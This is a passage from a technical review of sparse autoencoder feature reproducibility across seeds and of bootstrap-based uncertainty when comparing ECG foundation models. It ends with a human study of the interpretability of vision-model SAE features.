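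The omitted features are probably less reproducible. In the GPT-2 experiments described below, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The selection would then make whole dictionaries look more reproducible than they are. It can also make them look less reproducible. If a feature is the 250th most active in one seed and the 260th in another, it drops out of the second set, and its counterpart in the first goes unmatched even though the two match perfectly.

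Most importantly, the selection ignores the concepts. The feature that best tracks QRS duration might not be among the 256, in which case its reproducibility doesn't enter the score. A more relevant test would take the feature chosen for each of the 49 concepts in one seed and look for it in the other two, in two ways:

- by the cosine between decoder directions
- by the correlation between the two features' values on the same test patients

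The second test matters because an SAE's encoder can detect nearly the same thing in two runs even when the decoder directions differ. If the heart-rate features from two seeds have decoder directions with a cosine of 0.4 but their activations have a correlation of 0.95 across patients, a cardiologist can use either. If the correlation is 0.3, the two features are different even if their accessibility scores are equally good. Duan and Qiu already have the SAEs needed for this test.

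### What 96 runs on one model show

Gerasimov and colleagues have by far the most detailed evidence on individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a budget of 64. The layer has 768 dimensions, as do the layers of the ECG models. All the runs used the same data in the same order, so they differed only in their random initialisation.

On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features were near one end of the scale or the other, with roughly half stable and about one in ten unstable.

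To see which features matter, they set groups of features to zero and measured the damage. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable groups barely reduced the variance explained and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions. Removing the smaller stable groups did clearly more harm to both.

Unstable features also respond to word fragments more often than stable ones do, and to phrases less often. Descriptions written by a language model mention a "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words that begin with "Div", and a typical stable one to the phrase "no longer". GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.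 It isn't obvious what the ECG equivalent of a word fragment would be.

Even the unstable features shared structure across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions spanned by one run's unstable features and found that they captured nearly as much of another run's unstable features as of the first run's. This fits the idea that each run learns different directions within a shared region.

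This happens in an artificial example, where activations in 32 dimensions were built from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the SAEs found a similar region for the 20 features each time.

The real case is less extreme than the artificial one, because the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy much more than a narrow plane. Their effective dimension is 450 to 500 out of 768, or 59% to 65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their example shows a mechanism sufficient to produce unstable features but doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

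Stability also depends on the layer and the dictionary width. With 16,384 features, the share of unstable features in GPT-2 was 22% at layer 4, 8% at layer 7 and 3% at layer 10. Widening the dictionary to 65,536 features cut the share at layer 4 to 9%, but in the middle of Pythia-160M the same change raised it from 6% to 47%. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller SAEs tend to have more of their features in common. No simple rule about width fits all these results, so models need to be compared at matched depths and widths on this score as much as on the others.

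### Features settle later than reconstruction

Low agreement between seeds can also result from too little training. Liu tracked SAEs during their training on a small transformer that had been trained to do modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by the 20th pass over the data, when directions from different seeds still matched no better than random ones. The mean maximum cosine then kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times its chance level. A researcher who stopped training when the loss flattened would have concluded that the features were irreproducible.

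Reproducibility also depends on the amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features was 2% with 5 million activations and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction and the accuracy of a single-feature probe were already close to the reference at 5 million. So the features can still change with more data even when reconstruction and accessibility scores are good.

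When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then stayed at about 8%. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as data grows, but only if the best solution is unique apart from the order of its features, which it isn't in the electrical-axis example.

By these standards, the ECG SAEs trained very briefly. Each trained on about two million activations, including repeats, compared with a billion for a standard GPT-2 SAE in Gerasimov and colleagues' study. MIMIC-IV-ECG supplies almost five times as many training ECGs as PTB-XL, but ECG-FM's score was much the same on both databases (0.378 and 0.371). Since the number of steps was also the same, training length may have limited the score more than the amount of data did. The low matched cosines may therefore reflect the short training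 more than the models.

This is a serious problem for ranking models by reproducibility after equal numbers of steps. Suppose that two models' SAEs would both reach a matched cosine of 0.80 with enough training, but at different speeds:

$$m(t) = 0.80\,(1 - e^{-t/T})$$

Here *t* is the number of steps, and *T* is 5,000 for model A and 20,000 for model B.

| Steps | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
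| 8,000 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

A appears far more reproducible at 8,000 steps, but the difference has almost disappeared after 80,000. Liu reports a similar effect on Pythia-410M, where dictionaries seemed to become unstable above a certain width, but this threshold disappeared with enough training.

Training all SAEs for the same number of steps is still sensible for *R*², which settles early. For reproducibility, it would be fairer to train each model's SAEs until the matched cosine stops rising, and to publish the curve of matched cosine against training steps. A first check needs only the 18 SAEs at the middle depth with *E* = 8, trained for 32,000 steps instead of 8,000 and saved every 8,000. If the six curves flatten and keep their order, the existing ranking is believable. If they are all still rising, the ranking measures how quickly the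 SAEs become reproducible during training.

### Can training make features more stable?

Changing the SAE's design can raise stability considerably, usually at a price. These are some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 at layer 7, all with 16,384 features:

| SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
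| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |

The early ReLU design is by far the most stable but has the worst reconstruction. BatchTopK, which Duan and Qiu use, is about as unstable as TopK. For TopK, a larger budget makes features less stable, so a matched budget could also distort the ECG models' reproducibility scores if it suits some models better than others.

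Jedryszek and Crook add a penalty on large weights. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the share of live features that met the strict rule across three seeds rose from less than 2% to about 35%. But most features died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in the setting where they counted. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a better dictionary size, but they didn't compare the result with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 features. The penalty would be awkward for comparing models because it could leave each model with a different number of features, undoing the matching of widths.

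Another method, from Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, leaves the nominal width alone. In a standard SAE, a feature's encoder direction **e** and decoder direction **w** can drift apart during training, which gives different runs more ways to differ. Brzozowski and Chung force **e** · **w** = 1 by computing the encoder direction from a freely trained vector **a**:

$$\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{a} + \frac{1-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

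If **w** = (1, 0) and **a** = (0.2, 0.5), for example, **a** · **w** is 0.2, so the formula adds 0.8**w** and gives **e** = (1, 0.5). On two language models, this method made dictionaries from different seeds more similar, nearly eliminated dead features and generally improved reconstruction. It seems the most promising method for the ECG study, where the widest dictionaries have so many dead features, but nobody has tried it on so few recordings.

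Researchers can also pool features from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues merged near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It explained nearly as much variance as a normal one. Its score on single-feature probing rose from 0.656 to 0.673, and its scores on two tests that remove features fell slightly. Pooling multiplies the training compute needed for a model comparison by the number of source runs, although fairly small pools worked well.

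Some apparent gains in stability are artificial. The easiest way to get identical dictionaries is to start every run from the same weights and train it on the same data. Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs, which tie features to typical data points, appeared stable because the runs shared their starting directions, a milder version of the same problem. Liu reports that restarting dead features during training raised the mean maximum cosine to 0.888 by the tenth pass, but it then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts. A stability score should come from runs with independent starting weights, measured well after any intervention such as restarting features.

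### Is a reproducible feature a meaningful one?

Reproducibility does rule out some false positives. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but the automated interpretability scores could still be high. Someone who read only the descriptions might have trusted features that would not appear in the next run. The randomised ECG encoders suggested earlier would allow the same check.

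A feature can appear in every run and still be misleading. Principal component analysis gives the same directions each time, apart from their signs, and Cunningham and colleagues found those directions less interpretable than SAE features. An active budget that is too small pushes every run towards directions that mix concepts, so runs with different seeds may learn the same wrong mixture. Electrical interference in the recordings could also produce a very reproducible feature of no clinical interest.

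It is also a mistake to dismiss a feature because it doesn't reappear in another training run. Each direction in the electrical-axis example carries real information about the heart, although another run would divide the circle differently. Gerasimov and colleagues found that when they continued training the pooled SAE, some of its features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help reconstruction. For concepts like the electrical axis, researchers should report what the group of features represents together and avoid labelling each feature separately.

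Features whose directions match closely may still do different things. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing matched features has the same effect on a model's output, and recommends reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine. In the vision model DINOv2, the share that passes rises from layer 6 to layer 11. A high matched cosine in the middle of a model may therefore be weaker evidence that two features have the same effect than the same value near its end. Patil and colleagues make the opposite claim for their physics networks, that a feature's effect on the output is stable even though the features themselves are not. But the stability they cite is across retrained networks, so it doesn't show that two SAEs trained on the same network would agree.

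## Stating uncertainty from patients, seeds and design

On PTB-XL, ECG-JEPA leads ECG-FM by 0.020 in accessibility, and CARDIAC-FM leads ECG-FM by 0.018 in coverage. Either gap could come from which patients are in the test set, the SAE seeds, or the depths and widths that Duan and Qiu chose, and each possibility requires a separate calculation.

### Why records from one patient count for less

PTB-XL's test set has 3,325 ECGs from 2,862 patients. Two ECGs from one patient show the same heart, often with the same conduction fault, so the second adds less information than an ECG from another patient would. If every ECG appeared ten times in the data, the usual standard error would shrink by a factor of √10 with no new information.

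The design effect measures how much this matters. If every patient has *m* records and any two of a patient's records have a correlation of ρ, the variance of an average over all records exceeds the variance for independent records by the factor

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

*An imbalance in cluster sizes does not lead to notable loss*, a paper on clinical trials, defines ρ as the share of the variance that lies between clusters. The clusters here are patients. With ρ = 0.5 as an illustration:

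| Test set | Records | Patients | *m* | DE | Equivalent independent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL | 3,325 | 2,862 | 1.16 | 1.08 | about 3,080 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | 19,972 | 6,609 | 3.02 | 2.01 | about 9,930 |

Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect. Treating records as independent would therefore make intervals about 4% too narrow on PTB-XL, which hardly matters, and about 30% too narrow on MIMIC-IV-ECG.

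A ρ of 0.5 is high for some fields. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but two recordings of one heart should be more alike than two students in a seminar. Language-model tests show how much ρ can vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without clustering. On DROP, where many questions share a passage of text, the clustered error was 3.05 times the unclustered one. With the 9,622 questions and 588 passages Miller lists, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.54. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09. In the ECG study, ρ probably differs between concepts too, since a person's QRS duration changes less from day to day than their heart rate.

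The formula also assumes that every patient has the same number of records. For unequal numbers, *m* becomes the mean number of records multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the number of records divided by its mean:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + \big(\bar m\,(1+\text{CV}^2) - 1\big)\rho$$

Hospital patients differ a lot in how often they have an ECG. If the CV of records per patient were 1 on MIMIC-IV-ECG, the design effect would be 3.52 instead of 2.01, and the 19,972 records would be equivalent to about 5,670 independent ones, fewer than the number of patients. PTB-XL averages 1.16 records per patient, so its patients cannot all have the same number. Even the most equal split possible, with 463 patients having two records and the rest having one, gives a design effect of 1.14 instead of 1.08.

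The published intervals suggest that patients are indeed what counts. ECG-JEPA's 95% interval for accessibility is ±0.008 on PTB-XL and ±0.0055 on MIMIC-IV-ECG, a ratio of 0.68. The numbers of patients predict a ratio of 0.66, and the numbers of records predict 0.41. (The concept lists differ as well, so the agreement may be partly luck.)

### The paired patient-cluster bootstrap

Miller gives a formula for clustered standard errors that doesn't require guessing ρ. He considers bootstrapping (resampling the data many times) unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. The ECG scores are complicated because each combines results from 75 SAEs per model, and coverage also depends on a threshold. Bootstrapping handles both without a new formula.

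*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) advises drawing bootstrap samples in the same way as the original sample. PTB-XL's researchers collected patients, who came with one or more records each, so the procedure draws patients:

1. Compute every SAE's feature values for all 3,325 test records once, and keep them.
2. Draw 2,862 patients at random with replacement. Keep all the records of each drawn patient, and count them twice if the patient comes up twice.
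3. Recompute the scores of all 450 SAEs on this same draw, using the features already chosen on training data.
4. For each model, average the scores over widths, depths and seeds.
5. Subtract the models' averages from each other, which gives 15 differences for six models.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a total of 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the 2,000 values of a difference is its 95% interval.

Step 3 makes the comparison paired. Suppose models A and B score 0.9 and 0.8 on one patient, 0.5 and 0.4 on another, and 0.1 and 0.0 on a third. Each model's average depends heavily on which patients a draw contains, but A's lead is 0.1 in every draw. Drawing patients separately for each model would make this lead look very uncertain.

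### Overlapping intervals do not settle a difference

Checking whether two models' separate intervals overlap is a common but misleading way to compare them, even without pairing. The accessibility intervals of CARDIAC-FM (0.322 to 0.339) and ST-MEM (0.304 to 0.325) overlap, but if the two errors were independent, the difference would be 0.017 ± 0.014, which excludes zero. Independent errors partly cancel, so the uncertainty of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate uncertainties.

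Pairing reduces it further. If the two models' averages have a correlation of *c* across draws, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2c\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The 0.018 gap in coverage between CARDIAC-FM and ECG-FM shows how much depends on *c*. Their separate intervals imply standard errors of about 0.0125 and 0.0135:

| Correlation *c* | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
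|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | −0.018 to 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.013 | −0.008 to 0.044 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.002 to 0.034 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.006 to 0.030 |

CARDIAC-FM's lead is significant if *c* is above about 0.75, but readers can't calculate *c* from the two separate intervals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about leaderboards, where one error bar per model can't in general show whether every difference is significant. Miller recommends publishing the differences between models' scores, with their standard errors and the correlation between the scores.

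A paired test can detect small differences. In the input check described earlier, putting the recordings on a common time grid changed CARDIAC-FM's mean correlation by only −0.0058, but the paired interval (−0.0095 to −0.0022) excludes zero.

### Why the feature values must stay fixed

With BatchTopK, an input's active features depend on the other inputs in its batch. In the earlier example, input P had a squared error of 0, while input Q had no active features and a squared error of 1.25. If a bootstrap draw contained Q twice and left out P, and the researcher re-encoded the draw, each copy of Q would get one feature and Q's error would fall to 0.25. If the draw instead contained P twice, re-encoding it would raise P's error from 0 to 4.

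The resulting interval would mix variation from the choice of patients with variation from which other patients were in each patient's batch. Duan and Qiu avoid this by encoding the test set once, in its original order and in batches of 256, and then only reweighting the patients' contributions. They also fix the mean activation in the denominator of *R*² at its value for the full test set.

Fixing the feature values removes the batch effect from the interval, but the score still depends on the order in which the patients are encoded, because the same patients would have slightly different values in another order. The effect is probably small with 256 records in a batch, and encoding the test set in a few random orders would measure it. Using Bussmann and colleagues' fixed threshold would be better because it would avoid the problem.

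### What the PTB-XL intervals show

These are the 95% intervals from 2,000 draws of patients:

| Model | *R*² | Accessibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.936–0.937 | 0.322–0.339 | 0.772–0.821 |
| CSFM | 0.963–0.965 | 0.255–0.277 | 0.613–0.682 |
| ECG-FM | 0.939–0.940 | 0.322–0.340 | 0.753–0.806 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.972–0.972 | 0.343–0.359 | 0.761–0.794 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.985–0.985 | 0.258–0.285 | 0.620–0.702 |
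| ST-MEM | 0.915–0.917 | 0.304–0.325 | 0.690–0.750 |

All 15 differences between pairs of models are significant for *R*², and 13 are significant for each of accessibility and coverage. The paper's text doesn't name the pairs without significant differences, but the two closest pairs in accessibility, ECG-FM with CARDIAC-FM and HuBERT-ECG with CSFM, are likely candidates.

Interval overlap is a bad test for significant differences here. Four pairs of models have overlapping accessibility intervals, but only two pairs failed to differ significantly, so at least two pairs differ significantly despite the overlap. For coverage, five pairs overlap and at least three of them differ significantly. A table of the 15 differences would show whether CARDIAC-FM's lead over ECG-FM is one of these, which matters to anyone who wants to call CARDIAC-FM the leader in coverage.

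### Correcting for 15 comparisons

Fifteen tests give chance 15 opportunities. If the models were all equal and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. Duan and Qiu use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant:

1. Sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest.
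2. Compare the *i*-th smallest with (*i*/*M*) × 0.05, where *M* is the number of tests.
3. Find the largest *i* that meets its limit, and declare that result and all those with smaller *p*-values significant.

Four tests might have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.030, 0.035 and 0.200, with respective limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05. The third value is below its limit, so the first three results all count as significant, even though the second is above its own limit. The stricter Bonferroni correction would apply the 0.0125 limit to every test, and only the first result would be significant.

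For 13 of 15 tests to pass, the 13th smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.043. If the method's assumptions hold, fewer than one of the 13 findings should be false on average. The correction applies within each score, so a reader who searches all 45 comparisons for an interesting result has somewhat less protection against false findings.

### The probability of ranking first

Duan and Qiu also report how often each model comes first across the bootstrap draws. This rank-1 probability is 1.000 for HuBERT-ECG on *R*². Judging by the intervals, it should also be above 99% for ECG-JEPA on accessibility.

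Lower rank-1 probabilities are easy to misread. A value of 84%, for example, is weak evidence that a model is better. A model that leads by one standard error ranks first in about 84% of draws, but two equally good models differ by at least that much in 32% of comparisons.

For any real difference, however small, the probability also approaches 1 as the test set grows. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, propose a measure without this problem. They estimate how often method A beats method B in a single run, and call the difference meaningful if this happens at least 75% of the time and chance can't explain it. In their simulations, this rule missed about 30% of meaningful differences, while comparing averages against a typical published improvement missed about 90%. Both rules had false positive rates of about 5% or less.

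The ECG study could apply the same idea to its 75 matched blocks. If ECG-JEPA beat ECG-FM on accessibility in 70 of them, a researcher who trains only one SAE per model could expect the same winner. If it won only 45, the average lead would be of little use to that researcher. The number of wins can be computed from the released scores, but blocks at neighbouring widths aren't independent, so the 75 blocks provide less evidence than 75 separate experiments would.

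### The lopsided coverage intervals

CARDIAC-FM's coverage is 0.806, with an interval from 0.772 to 0.821. The interval extends 0.034 below the score but only 0.015 above it. Accessibility intervals, which come from the same correlations, are nearly symmetric.

| Model | Coverage | Distance to lower limit | Distance to upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.806 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| CSFM | 0.659 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
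| ECG-FM | 0.788 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.772 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.663 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| ST-MEM | 0.726 | 0.036 | 0.024 |

Counting the concepts that pass a threshold could produce this. With 3,325 records, a weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.017. A concept whose correlation is 0.21 passes the 0.20 threshold in the original sample but in only about 72% of bootstrap draws, and one at 0.19 fails originally but passes in about 28% of draws. If ten concepts are at 0.21 and four are at 0.19, the original count includes ten of these 14, but the average draw includes 10 × 0.72 + 4 × 0.28 ≈ 8.3. Coverage would then fall by 1.7 of 49 concepts, or 0.034, only because the draws add noise.

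The shift is downward when more concepts lie just above the threshold than just below it, and upward when more lie just below. ECG-JEPA's interval leans upward, so it may have several concepts just below 0.20. A histogram of each model's correlations around the threshold would test this explanation.

If it is right, the intervals are slightly misplaced. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* stresses that bootstrap draws centre on the observed score and are useful for estimating its error. If the draws typically fall below the observed coverage, the observed coverage probably falls below the true one for the same reason. A standard correction is to reflect the limits around the observed score, which gives 0.791 to 0.840 for CARDIAC-FM and 0.750 to 0.783 for ECG-JEPA. These intervals don't overlap, although the published ones do. I wouldn't trust either the published or the reflected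 limits to the second decimal, since the bootstrap can be unreliable for scores that depend on a few borderline cases. Mean |*r*| has no threshold, so it is the safer score for close comparisons.

### What the patient intervals leave out

The patient bootstrap keeps the foundation models, the SAEs and the chosen features fixed. Its intervals therefore cover new patients from the same source, measured with the same SAEs. Other claims need other kinds of resampling:

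| To generalise to | Resample | Available in the ECG study |
|---|---|---|
| New patients from the same source | Patients | 2,862 on PTB-XL, 6,609 on MIMIC-IV-ECG |
| Newly trained SAEs | SAE training runs | Three seeds per setting |
| Other clinical concepts | Concepts, or families of concepts | 49, and seven in the repeat |
| Other hospitals | Hospitals | Two databases |
| A pretraining method | Pretrained copies of each model | One per model |

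The unreported parts of the uncertainty can be much larger than the reported ones. ECG-JEPA's correlations vary widely between concepts, and the middle half lie between 0.250 and 0.442. If the 49 concepts were a random sample from a longer list, that spread would imply an interval of about ±0.040 for the model's mean accessibility, five times the patient interval. Differences between models would be more precise than this if the models were paired by concept. A bootstrap should keep near-duplicate concepts together, such as heart rate and the RR interval, as it does a patient's records.

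The difference between databases is larger still. ST-MEM's *R*² interval on PTB-XL is 0.915 to 0.917, but its score on MIMIC-IV-ECG is 0.960. Three of the 15 significant differences in *R*² also changed direction, because the bottom three models reversed their order. The MIMIC-IV-ECG scores come from other patients and newly trained SAEs, which the PTB-XL intervals never covered, so these changes don't make the intervals wrong. A researcher with data from many hospitals could hold out whole hospitals, as pwesp does in the medical-image code discussed earlier, where the test set comes entirely from three institutions absent from training. With two ECG databases, a bootstrap over hospitals would be pointless, and it is best to report both results separately.

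Variation between pretraining runs matters if the claim is about a pretraining method, for example that predicting a teacher's representations produces more accessible concepts than masking does. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained the language model BERT 25 times with different seeds and measured how strongly a system built on each copy linked occupations with gender. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, though only the seeds differed, so a study of one copy could have reported a value anywhere in that range. The ECG comparison has one released copy of each model, so its rankings apply only to those copies, which is enough for someone choosing one to download.

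Sellam and colleagues also show what happens when an analysis ignores one source of variation. They compared two ways of reducing the gender bias, using 25 pretrained copies for each and 60 occupations, and computed the *p*-value of the difference three times:

| What they resampled | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the seeds would have announced a clear improvement. With both sources included, the evidence is weak.

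### The bootstrap over depths and seeds

Duan and Qiu run a second bootstrap to capture variation across depths and seeds, which the patient bootstrap leaves out. They average over widths, then resample the five depths and the three seeds with replacement 10,000 times. The intervals in their tables all come from the patient bootstrap.

Three seeds are very few to resample. There are 27 equally likely ordered draws of three seeds, but only ten distinct combinations:

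| Type of draw | Distinct combinations | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One seed three times | 3 | 3/27 |
| One seed twice and another once | 6 | 18/27 |
| Each seed once | 1 | 6/27 |

One draw in nine therefore uses only one seed and does not average over seeds. Running 10,000 draws instead of 1,000 makes the percentages more precise but adds no information about how a fourth seed would behave.

The bootstrap also understates the variance of the mean of *n* values by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, because it measures the spread around the sample's own mean. With three seeds, the variance is a third too small and the standard error is 18% too small.

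If a researcher resamples only the three seeds, the 95% interval runs from the lowest seed's score to the highest. A resample draws the lowest seed all three times with a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, and the same holds for the highest seed. If the errors are symmetrical, all three seeds fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval covers the true mean only 75% of the time.

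For example, if three seeds score 0.340, 0.350 and 0.360, the bootstrap interval is 0.340 to 0.360. The usual *t* interval, which allows for the small sample, is 0.325 to 0.375.

### Should anyone resample the depths?

Anyone who repeated the study would use the same five depths, so they are not a random sample. A bootstrap draw of the depths omits the last layer with probability (4/5)⁵, or 33%, although every repeat of the study would include it.

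Resampling depths also treats a known pattern as uncertainty. On MIMIC-IV-ECG, bootstrapping the average accessibility at the five depths gives an interval of about ±0.015 around their mean. But most of the spread comes from the drop at the last layer, which would very likely appear in a repeat.

The case for resampling is stronger for the difference between two models. If A leads B by 0.02 at all five depths, the interval for the difference is narrow. If A leads by 0.20 at one depth and trails slightly at the others, the interval is wide, which usefully shows that the lead is uneven. A plot of the five differences shows this too, along with where the lead comes from. I would keep the depths fixed, publish the difference at each depth, and check whether the ranking changes when any one depth is left out. I would treat the widths the same way, and Duan and Qiu already keep them fixed.

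### Better ways to handle seeds

The most direct remedy is to train more SAEs. The last column assumes that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.010:

| Seeds | Distinct resamples | Draws that use one seed | Share of variance missed | 95% *t* interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 in 9 | 1/3 | ±0.025 |
| 5 | 126 | 1 in 625 | 1/5 | ±0.012 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 1 in a billion | 1/10 | ±0.007 |

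Using ten seeds across the whole grid would increase the number of SAEs from 450 to 1,500, while using ten seeds only at the middle depth with *E* = 8 would add just 42 to the original 450.

More seeds have a limit, though, if all the runs share something else. Bouthillier and colleagues show that when *k* runs share a fixed choice, such as one split of the data, their results are correlated and the variance of their average is

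$$\frac{V}{k}\,\big(1 + (k-1)\rho\big)$$

where *V* is the variance of one run. The bracket is the design effect again, with training runs in place of a patient's records. If ρ is 0.5, three runs reduce the variance to 0.67*V*, ten reduce it to 0.55*V*, and no number of runs gets it below 0.5*V*.

In five machine-learning tasks, they found that resampling the data changed results most, and that the variance from random initialisation was generally less than half as large. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) likewise found more variation from changing the data subsets than from changing the model seeds. Neither study involved SAEs, but each new SAE run could train on a fresh resample of the training patients as well as a new seed, with no extra compute per run. All six models should get the same resamples, to keep the comparison paired.

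A mixed-effects model gets more out of the runs that already exist. It splits each score into a fixed part and random parts:

$$y_{mqEs} = \mu_{mqE} + u_{ms} + \varepsilon_{mqEs}$$

Here *μ* is the expected score of model *m* at depth *q* and expansion factor *E*, *u* is the shift that seed *s* adds to this model's score at every depth and expansion factor, and *ε* is the noise from a single training run.

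The width of the correct interval depends heavily on the size of *u*. Suppose again that the standard deviation between seeds is 0.010. If *u* is zero, the noise in each of a model's 75 SAEs is independent, and their average has a standard error of about 0.0012. Combining this with ECG-JEPA's patient standard error of 0.0041 gives 0.0043, so the published interval is nearly right. If all the variation is in *u*, a seed that scores high at one depth scores high at every depth, and the model has only three independent values. The seed standard error is then 0.0058, the total is 0.0071, and the published interval should be about 70% wider.

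I expect *u* to be small, because the same seed leads to unrelated SAEs when the activations come from different layers. Anyone can check this with the released scores by testing whether a seed that scores above average at one depth tends to do so at the others. The mixed-effects model has weaknesses too, because it usually assumes that all six models have equally noisy scores and it estimates *u* from only three seeds per model.

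The simplest option is to print every seed's score, which requires no assumptions and lets readers see an outlier. This doesn't replace an interval, because even when two models are equally good, one or the other wins with all three seeds a quarter of the time.

Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap combines the sources of uncertainty by drawing seeds and test examples separately within each resample. For the ECG models, each resample would use the same patients for all six models but draw seeds independently for each model, since there is little reason for seed 4311 to affect ECG-JEPA and ST-MEM alike. The method needs more than three seeds to work well. For the more routine parts, researchers can now use software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of language models.

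Before training anything, Duan and Qiu could run a test whose right answer is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. They could likewise treat ECG-JEPA's SAEs from seed 4311 as one model and those from seed 4312 as another, then run the paired patient bootstrap on them. Three pairs of seeds and six models give 18 such comparisons for each score. If many of them are significant, differences between seeds are large enough to be mistaken for differences between foundation models, and the patient intervals are too narrow for ranking the models.

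## Checking the scores against people and interventions

Computing an *R*² or a correlation doesn't require anyone to look at the features, so a model can score well on both even if people can't understand its features. Colin and colleagues tested this by showing people SAE features from six vision models.

### Where does a feature fire, and what is it?

Two of the six models, ViT-S and ViT-B, were trained on labelled images. The other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) are foundation models. Each model had one TopK SAE on its last layer, with *E* = 10 and an active budget of 38. The researchers used the same 559 images for every model, one from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each image, they picked the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's decision.

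For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activate it, heatmaps of where it fires in them, and a synthetic image that activates it as much as possible. They then did one of two tasks:

- In the localizability task, they clicked on the spot in a new image where they expected the feature to fire.
- In the semanticity task, they described the feature in a short text and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One model scored how well the description fitted the nine images (plausibility), and another scored how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement).

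About 13,400 responses from 377 people passed the quality checks. The table gives each model's median feature score, and its average confidence:

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
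| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. It is a fairer baseline than ViT-S, which had a narrower dictionary. The plausibility gaps are larger than they look because a description paired with the wrong feature already scores about 0.19, which puts ViT-B 0.083 above chance and SigLIP 0.063 above it.

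People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they located them least accurately and described them least consistently. A researcher who browses a few features and finds them clear is relying on the same feeling of confidence.

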